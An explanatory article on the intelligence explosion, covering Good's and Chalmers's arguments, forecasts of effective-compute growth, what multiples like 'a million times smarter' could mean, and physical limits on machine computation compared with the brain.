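# The intelligence explosion: how far beyond humans AI could go by mid-century, and why the results would be hard to predict

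## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The argument is that designing an AI system is intellectual work, so a system that does such work well enough can help design its successor, and a better successor can help more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, whether or not people still take part in it.

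People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could pass quickly from *human parity* to *superintelligence*. An AI system reaches human parity when it matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligence far exceeds people, including large expert organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. Some published figures for the eventual gap range from ten to a million times the human level.

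The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". It also credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing the explosion mechanism in 1959, six years before he published the version that later writers quote.

### Good's argument

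*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could produce better machines. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would not need to invent anything else.

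Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition missing from shorter quotations. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in *Technological Singularity* (1993) but did not believe it would be met. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because the argument is about what would follow if such a machine were built, whenever that happened.

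Good (1962) gave more of the reasoning in an earlier version of the argument, suggesting that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a small percentage on top of that would buy the baby Newton "and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good based the comparison on evolution, which spent only about a million years on the human form. His example assumes that getting from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one is easy compared with getting from nothing to a lizard. Evolutionary time is weak evidence for that, because a step that took evolution a long time may not be hard for engineers.

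The argument also has a logical gap. Even if a machine can design better machines than people can, it does not immediately follow that it can design one better than itself.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers set out to close the gap. If people built the machine, he reasoned, then the machine is itself something people can design, so anything beyond the reach of human designers is also beyond the machine's own level. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

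1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Together they imply that, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

He gave two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers can in principle emulate a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. For premise 2 he relied on what he called "extendible methods", which are methods that are easy to improve. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, because its makers can refine it or train it for longer. Human reproduction is not, he argued, because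 people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them.

Good's explosion occurs in premise 3, which assumes what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis: a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. If the thesis is true, that system can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and the nth generation will be at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

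The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the thesis, because self-improvement could fade instead of accelerating if returns to AI research diminish. Chalmers considered a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if the series never ends, the total increase is only about 21 per cent. He thought the opposite pattern at least as likely, because small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, who helped to give the world the computer, whereas an average person in his place would have produced nothing of importance. One anecdote about human beings cannot settle whether returns to AI research rise or fall.

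Another worry is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Chalmers answered that the argument does not require it to be. It requires some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and it requires the capacities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase along with it. Whether they would is a substantive question, and Chalmers found it easier to believe that scientific ability would increase in this way than that happiness would. He also conceded that the choice of scale matters, since an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will fail if that measure is suitably rescaled, for instance logarithmically.

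Defeaters are whatever keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a general loss of interest in the project, governments that stop it by law or force, and advanced AI systems that see no benefit in creating successors. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if it covered everything that could prevent an explosion, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for example, would make premise 3 false rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers admitted that resource limits are harder to classify. A laboratory without enough chips for its experiments may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but be unable to use it. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacles, but still found it far from obvious that any would arise.

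### Two routes to a large gap

Recursive self-improvement is one way for AI to get far ahead of people. The simplest example involves only speed. Suppose human-level AI systems design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers called this the speed explosion, traced it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other.

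Singular growth would reach infinity at a finite date, which no physical process can do. Chalmers accepted this and claimed only that speed and intelligence might rise to the limits set by physics, and that human brains are unlikely to be near those limits. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense does not require infinite growth; for Muehlhauser (2012), a program need only improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

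Growth in computing is the other route, and it works without any feedback. The key quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimated the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplied together, these give annual growth by a factor of 11.25, which they rounded down to ten.

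Tenfold growth every year for ten years is a ten-billion-fold increase. The world could then run more copies of an AI system than there are people for every copy it runs today. This calculation assumes a constant growth rate and does not require AI to do any research. If the systems matched human ability, billions of them would be working at once, and faster hardware might make each one much quicker than a person. Genewein and colleagues found it hard to argue that such a population would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single system exceeded human ability.

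The estimate depends heavily on the yearly growth rate because growth compounds. If effective compute grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would increase by a factor of about ten million in a decade, a thousand times less. Spending also cannot grow 2.5-fold every year for long, so Genewein and colleagues gave a second estimate that excludes spending, in which the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold yearly decline, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. This would make existing abilities cheaper but would not by itself create new ones. It is uncertain how much capability a given amount of effective compute would add, and Genewein and colleagues allowed for anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

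The routes can merge. Human researchers have largely produced the threefold yearly gain in algorithms. If AI takes over their work and does it faster, that yearly gain starts to rise, and steady growth in computing turns into self-improvement.

### The argument in five steps

The claim that AI could be vastly beyond human cognition by mid-century, with results that people could not foresee, combines these arguments with some further ones. In full it runs:

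1. AI reaches human parity.
2. Its capability keeps growing afterwards and does not level off near the human range.
3. There is much room above the human level, in hardware and in software.
4. The large gain arrives by about 2050.
5. People then cannot predict or follow events, except perhaps by making AI a close part of their own thinking.

A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. Good and Chalmers argued mainly for steps 1 to 3. Chalmers's time limits are too loose to support step 4, since his conclusion would still hold if superintelligence arrived in 2300. A date near 2050 needs evidence about actual rates of progress. Step 5 is a claim about human understanding. Good touched on it when he wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later made it central, describing the future beyond greater-than-human intelligence as unknowable.

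For step 1, Chalmers's first premise uses "AI" to mean a system as intelligent as an average person. Genewein and colleagues similarly define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Both standards are lower than human parity, which is measured against skilled people, so a forecast of AGI in their sense is not a forecast of parity. Superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

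### What the large numbers count

Writers usually state the size of the gap in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, three are a factor of a thousand, and six are a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. The upper end of the range from one to six orders of magnitude is therefore a hundred thousand times the lower end.

The figures in that range measure different things. Irving John Good guessed that computers would gain an advantage of "say a million" over the brain in pulse rate, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He did not take this for a millionfold advantage in intelligence, and he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to do a vast number of things in parallel. Vinge's million is a ratio of thinking speeds in a thought experiment about a mind confined by slower captors. Genewein and colleagues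 calculate that the cost of a fixed task would fall by a factor of about a million over ten years. Their figure for effective compute, which they translate into numbers of copies, is ten billion, and they have a superintelligence finishing a research effort ten times sooner. Chalmers stipulated his hundredfold increase on a scale of intelligence that he assumed for the sake of argument.

These numbers measure different quantities. A system that runs a million times faster than a brain may produce far less than a million times as much research, because some research time is spent waiting for experiments. No study appears to derive the range from ten to a million for any one quantity.

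### Supporters and critics

In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics had largely ignored the subject and left it to internet forums and popular books, but that has changed. Genewein and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, treat recursive improvement as one of four possible paths to superintelligence and say that it could explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between. They list the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have discussed a fast take-off or an intelligence explosion.

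The philosopher David Thorstad rejected the idea in a 2024 article, *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects that are profound but no larger than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. Earlier critics, including Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, denied that any computer could match human thought. If they were right, the argument would fail at its first step. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, although its definition of AI++ relies on a comparison with mice.

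## What does it mean to be a thousand or a million times more capable?

"A million times more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. People can often agree that one AI system is better than another, but saying how many times better requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, and no such scale for intelligence is generally accepted. Ratios are not meaningful on the Celsius scale, for example, because its zero is only the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C is warmer than a day at 10°C but not twice as warm. IQ has the same limitation because psychologists set the average score at 100 by convention, so a score of 200 would not mean twice the intelligence of an average person.

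In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) separates the problem of defining intelligence from the problem of putting numbers on it. Even researchers who agree that intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. Most AI tests measure capability, meaning the share of a set of tasks that a system completes. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new capabilities. On his view, if two systems do equally well on a wide range of tasks, one that needed a thousandth of the other's training data is more intelligent. Someone would also have to decide how much each capability counts towards the total. Even if everybody agreed on a single ranking, it would not show how many times more intelligent one system is than another. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise this difficulty than recognise the lack of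 a definition.

### The chess example

Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against each other. The scale is set so that, leaving draws aside, a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games for every game lost. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
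| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 2,400 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

A millionfold increase in the odds of winning corresponds to a gain of 2,400 Elo points. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points every year, its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of beating the opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year, and reach a million to one after 24 years. Over the same games, its share of wins climbs quickly at first and then hardly changes.

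An Elo rating is the logarithm of a quantity called strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. Ord pointed out that papers which describe chess AI as improving "only linearly" could equally well describe it as improving exponentially, and he thought it unclear which description is better. Progress in AI as a whole has the same ambiguity, and can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another. Chalmers conceded that his argument depends on the choice of scale, so this ambiguity matters in practice, because nobody has shown which scale is the natural one.

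Comparing the amount of computing gives another multiple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observed that exponentially more computing lets a fixed chess program search only linearly deeper, which seems to raise its Elo rating linearly. If, for illustration, each doubling of computing added 50 points, a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, would add 1,000 points. That corresponds to odds of roughly 300 to one against the original program. The same improvement could therefore be accurately described as millionfold or 300-fold, depending on whether one measures computing or the odds of winning.

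### Speed, numbers and quality

Some ratios are much clearer, and a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps to sort them. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms he described:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together.
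- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates speed with a mind that invents general relativity within an hour, and collective intelligence with a team of Einsteins.

Thinking speed is easy to express as a multiple of human speed. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom wrote that an emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at 10,000 times human speed. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The outside world would not speed up, so a one-day laboratory test would seem to last 27 years to a mind running 10,000 times faster than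 a person's. Speed also doesn't improve the quality of thinking, and someone with no gift for mathematics might fail to prove a hard theorem even in a thousand years.

Estimates of how much faster AI could think than humans often come from comparing the components of computers and brains. The online article *How smart could a superintelligence get?* notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, which makes transistors at least ten million times faster. Even if it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, an AI system could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The article assumes the figure of a thousand for the sake of argument, not as an estimate of the operations needed to simulate a real neuron.

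The number of copies is also easy to count, but a million copies do a million times the work only if the work divides into a million independent parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. One advantage groups of people have over a single fast mind is that their members know different things and try different approaches. Identical copies of an AI system might lack much of that advantage because they could share blind spots.

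Quality has no comparable unit of measurement. The guide says it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor", partly because intelligence can be improved in different ways. The clearest published multiples therefore describe speed or numbers, and a millionfold gain in either could leave quality unchanged, though perhaps not for long. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind, or a large enough group, could do the research needed to design a better mind.

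### Cost and research output

The cost of a fixed task can also be compared as a ratio, because the task stays the same. Genewein and colleagues estimated a fourfold yearly decline in computing costs, but the prices customers pay have fallen faster. They cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023. At the thirteenfold rate, a millionfold decline would take less than five and a half years, compared with ten at the fourfold rate. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition between suppliers, so hardware and algorithms have probably improved by less than prices have fallen. A cost ratio also can't be calculated for tasks that no system can do yet.

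Research output matters more to an intelligence explosion but is harder to count, because discoveries do not come in equal units. One alternative is to compare how long the same progress takes. If a field makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in ten at its earlier pace, its output has risen tenfold. This comparison depends on an estimate of what the field would have achieved without the change. It is also a poor guide to the labour involved, which can grow at a very different rate from output.

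A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. If he was right, science had thousands of times more workers in 2000 but produced about as many significant advances each year as in 1800. This is weak evidence about the size of the decline, because he had not put his analysis online and his way of counting may have missed advances that experts in a narrow field would recognise. Other commenters thought earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries.

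### What a time horizon measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known figures. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people about four hours. It might finish such a task in minutes, so the figure does not measure how long or how fast the system works.

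Ord compared time horizons with the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system typically runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system does tasks that last an hour each. At 99 per cent accuracy it fails about once in 100 hours, and at 99.9999 per cent about once in a million hours. The mean time between failures has increased ten-thousandfold, while accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point. At 100 per cent accuracy, the mean time between failures would be infinite.

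One measure of a system can therefore go to infinity on a particular date without anything impossible happening, because another measure of the same system only reaches its maximum. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Early mathematical descriptions of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

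Time horizons behave somewhat similarly. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of task length, the 50 per cent time horizon would be about 69 per cent of the mean time between failures, and the two would rise together. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable, at any length, on the kinds of task in METR's test, which Ord described as routine professional computer work. It might still be unable to keep learning after training, learn from a few examples or be creative. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing. The current test could not measure an infinite horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours.

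Large gains in reliability can have large practical effects. If a project has 1,000 steps and each must succeed, a system that is 99 per cent accurate per step will complete it about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, it will succeed about nine times in ten. The more accurate system fails a hundredth as often at each step, but it would be odd to call it a hundred times more intelligent.

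Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so Ord could ask whether growth would reach infinity at a finite date without first choosing between the quantity and its logarithm. But he warned that even unlimited growth in a narrow measure, such as effective compute, might not make a system good at everything. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance might level off where no such check exists.

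### A universal score

The best-known attempt to measure intelligence on a single scale for all possible agents comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything in which the agent acts, observes the results and receives rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. The agent's score is:

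Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

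The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. A simple program that learns which actions bring rewards would beat it. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent whose calculations no computer could carry out.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they considered it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the weights need some other justification,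 and different weights could rank the same agents differently.

The score gives every agent a number, but it doesn't give a millionfold gain a clear meaning. The weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. If people scored 0.01, even AIXI could score at most a hundred times as much. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little, because changing between reasonable languages adds at most a small, fixed number of bits. But adding only 20 bits to a program's length reduces its environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

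No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test was "not straightforward".

### Google DeepMind's working standard

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, used the universal score only as theoretical background. Their working standard for superintelligence compares AI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, a group roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work.

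The standard limits the experts to 2010 technology because it would otherwise keep rising as people's tools improve. Without that limit, the experts could even build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them.

The system must also be superhuman at virtually all tasks that interest people. This excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. One superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a collective in Bostrom's sense could qualify. The standard is a threshold, so it doesn't measure how far a system surpasses the experts.

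Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, called "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because the bar might be much higher if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought the name would mislead, because the system would still need people to get results that people find worthwhile.

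## How far above the human brain could machines go?

Known physics leaves room for machines that compute much faster than the brain and use far less energy for each step. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that a brain-sized computer could in principle run a million times as fast as a brain, a common figure for the possible gain in speed. Part of the case is that transistors switch much faster than neurons. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compared a neuron's peak of about 200 firings a second with an ordinary microprocessor's two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along the faster nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second, and light is three million times faster. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds.

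### Clock speed and thinking speed

Clock speed is a poor guide to thinking speed, because a processor does very little in one cycle. A language model, for example, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and its chip can read eight trillion bytes a second. The chip then needs an eightieth of a second per token, or about 25 million cycles at two billion cycles a second. Faster arithmetic would not help in this example, because the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

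Engineers can divide the model among many chips that read their shares of the parameters at the same time. The chips must then exchange results many times for every token, and the distance between them adds delay. During one cycle of a two-gigahertz processor, light travels 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, so it needs nearly 700 cycles to cross a data centre 100 metres long. Distance delays the brain less relative to its operating speed. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second can cross the brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, while a neuron firing 200 times a second has five milliseconds between firings.

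Heat is another obstacle. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If a machine the size of a brain did the same work a million times faster and used as much energy on each step, it would need 20 megawatts, enough for a small town, and would have to get rid of that much heat. Yudkowsky answered that each operation at a synapse, a junction between neurons, uses more than a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. A machine could therefore be much faster without being hotter if engineers could get close to the thermodynamic minimum. A larger machine would be easier to cool, but its signals would have further to travel.

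Existing AI systems produce text much faster than people do, though nowhere near a million times faster. People speak at about 150 words a minute. A model that generates 100 tokens a second, a common speed for commercial services, writes about 4,500 words a minute, or 30 times as many. Specialised chips have run some smaller models at more than 2,000 tokens a second, about 600 times the pace of speech.

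The gap in reading speed is wider. Genewein and colleagues noted that current language models can read several books within seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a book of 90,000 words, so a model that takes two seconds reads about 10,000 times as fast. Neither ratio measures speed of thought very well, because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write out pages of intermediate steps that an expert would skip.

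### How much the brain computes

To compare whole brains with whole computers, researchers estimate how much computation would reproduce what a brain does. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the signals that reach the brain's synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal every one to ten seconds on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes between one and 100 FLOP, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

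Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent. A single leading AI chip exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at low numerical precision, so on his central estimate the hardware for one human-level mind is already on sale. Nobody can confirm this without the software. The number of operations per signal is also partly a guess, because neuroscientists do not know how much of the chemistry inside a neuron matters for thinking.

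### The energy limit

Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought used the limit to make a rough estimate of how much more energy-efficient chips could become. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least eight bits. Forethought assumed ten erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which puts the ceiling at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 achieved about 10¹³, leaving room for an improvement of about three million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If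 chips in 2026 are twice as efficient, the remaining room for improvement is about 1.5 million times.

The same sum works for the brain. At 20 watts, Carlsmith's range gives the following efficiencies.

| System | FLOP per joule | Possible improvement before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP a second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 60 million times |
| AI chip, 2025 | 10¹³ | 3 million times |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000 times |
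| Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,000 times |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about five times as energy-efficient as a 2025 chip, and the best possible conventional computer would be 600,000 times as energy-efficient as the brain. The second ratio is close to the millionfold figure for speed, but it measures efficiency. A designer could use the gain to make an AI think faster, run more copies of it or use less electricity.

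Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic assumption, since it counts little more than the information lost between the inputs and the result. Ordinary circuits lose information at almost every logic gate, and a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of gates. At 1,000 erasures per operation, chips could improve only about 30,000-fold. Chips also use much of their energy to move data, which the calculation leaves out.

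The ceiling could also be higher, because Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. A reversible computer, in which every step can be run backwards, could in principle go beyond the limit, though no one has built a practical one.

Chips based on present technology will stop becoming more efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit. Forethought cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that chips of the current type can become about 200 times more efficient, or roughly two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude depend on technology that does not yet exist. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports that Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on each chip, has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure.

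### Room for more chips and better software

Efficiency per chip is only one part of effective compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separately estimated how far software, chip technology and chip production could go, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Source of growth | Room in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
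| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

The production figure is based on energy use. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. Forethought supposed that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000. Collecting all the Sun's output would add a further factor of about a billion, but would require engineering on the scale of the solar system.

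The software figure is the largest and the least certain. It concerns training efficiency, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training computation. The estimate starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, uses 10²⁴ FLOP to become an expert. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden supposed that the first AI able to take over all AI research would need 10²⁸ FLOP of training. If each operation is as useful in the machine as in the brain, human learning is 10,000 times more efficient. They widened this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six, because both numbers are uncertain.

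Human learning is probably not the best possible, so they also listed ways to improve on it and guessed how much each might contribute.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data, such as clearer teaching | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
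| The best features of different human brains combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication within teams | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000, or four orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten because 14 seemed extreme and some of the items might overlap. They then added the two to six orders needed to match human learning, for a total of 6 to 16. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed a gap of five orders below human learning and about seven above it, for a total of about 12, though they give 13 in their summary.

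The factor with the widest range is the brain's shortage of data, an idea that comes from research on language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that a model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and a person who takes in one piece of data a second receives only a billion in 30 years. If synapses are like parameters, the Chinchilla rule implies that the brain is far too large for its data, and that a smaller network with more data could match it with about a thirty-thousandth of the training computation. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and one piece of data a second is an arbitrary count of what the eyes and ears take in. Counting a thousand a second would make the shortage a thousand times smaller.

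Readers commenting online complained that the paper's range was too narrow. One asked why a better learning algorithm should give at most a 30-fold improvement, rather than 300-fold or three-million-fold, since no known physical limit rules those figures out. Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant knowledge for rough guesses, and that this item covered every improvement nobody had thought to list. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range. Another reader doubted that 14 orders of magnitude was too extreme, because the cost of transistors had fallen by about eight orders between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors had more room to improve because they started out far worse than anything evolution had produced.

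The objection is sound, and the range could be wrong in either direction. A fixed computer can run only a finite number of programs, so one must be the best, but no one knows how to work out how good it is. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found on record was about a hundredfold over three years, for language models at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system. The range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is therefore based on informed guesses and is less well supported than the energy calculation.

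Increasing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude would not make a system a trillion times more intelligent. Davidson and colleagues noted that each step from one GPT model to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about a thousandfold increase. If that pattern held, software improvements could provide four more such steps, and better chips could add two. Using all the energy available on Earth would bring the total to fewer than eight. An intelligence explosion might not get that far, since progress could slow long before it reached any limit.

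### Chimpanzees and people

Physical limits show that faster and larger computers are possible, but not that they would be much more intelligent. As evidence that much greater intelligence is possible, Yudkowsky and others have pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about six or seven million years ago, and the two species differ in only one or two per cent of the DNA that can be compared directly. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. If such a modest biological change made so much difference, further changes to the design might do so again, and there is no obvious reason to think evolution stopped at the highest possible level of intelligence.

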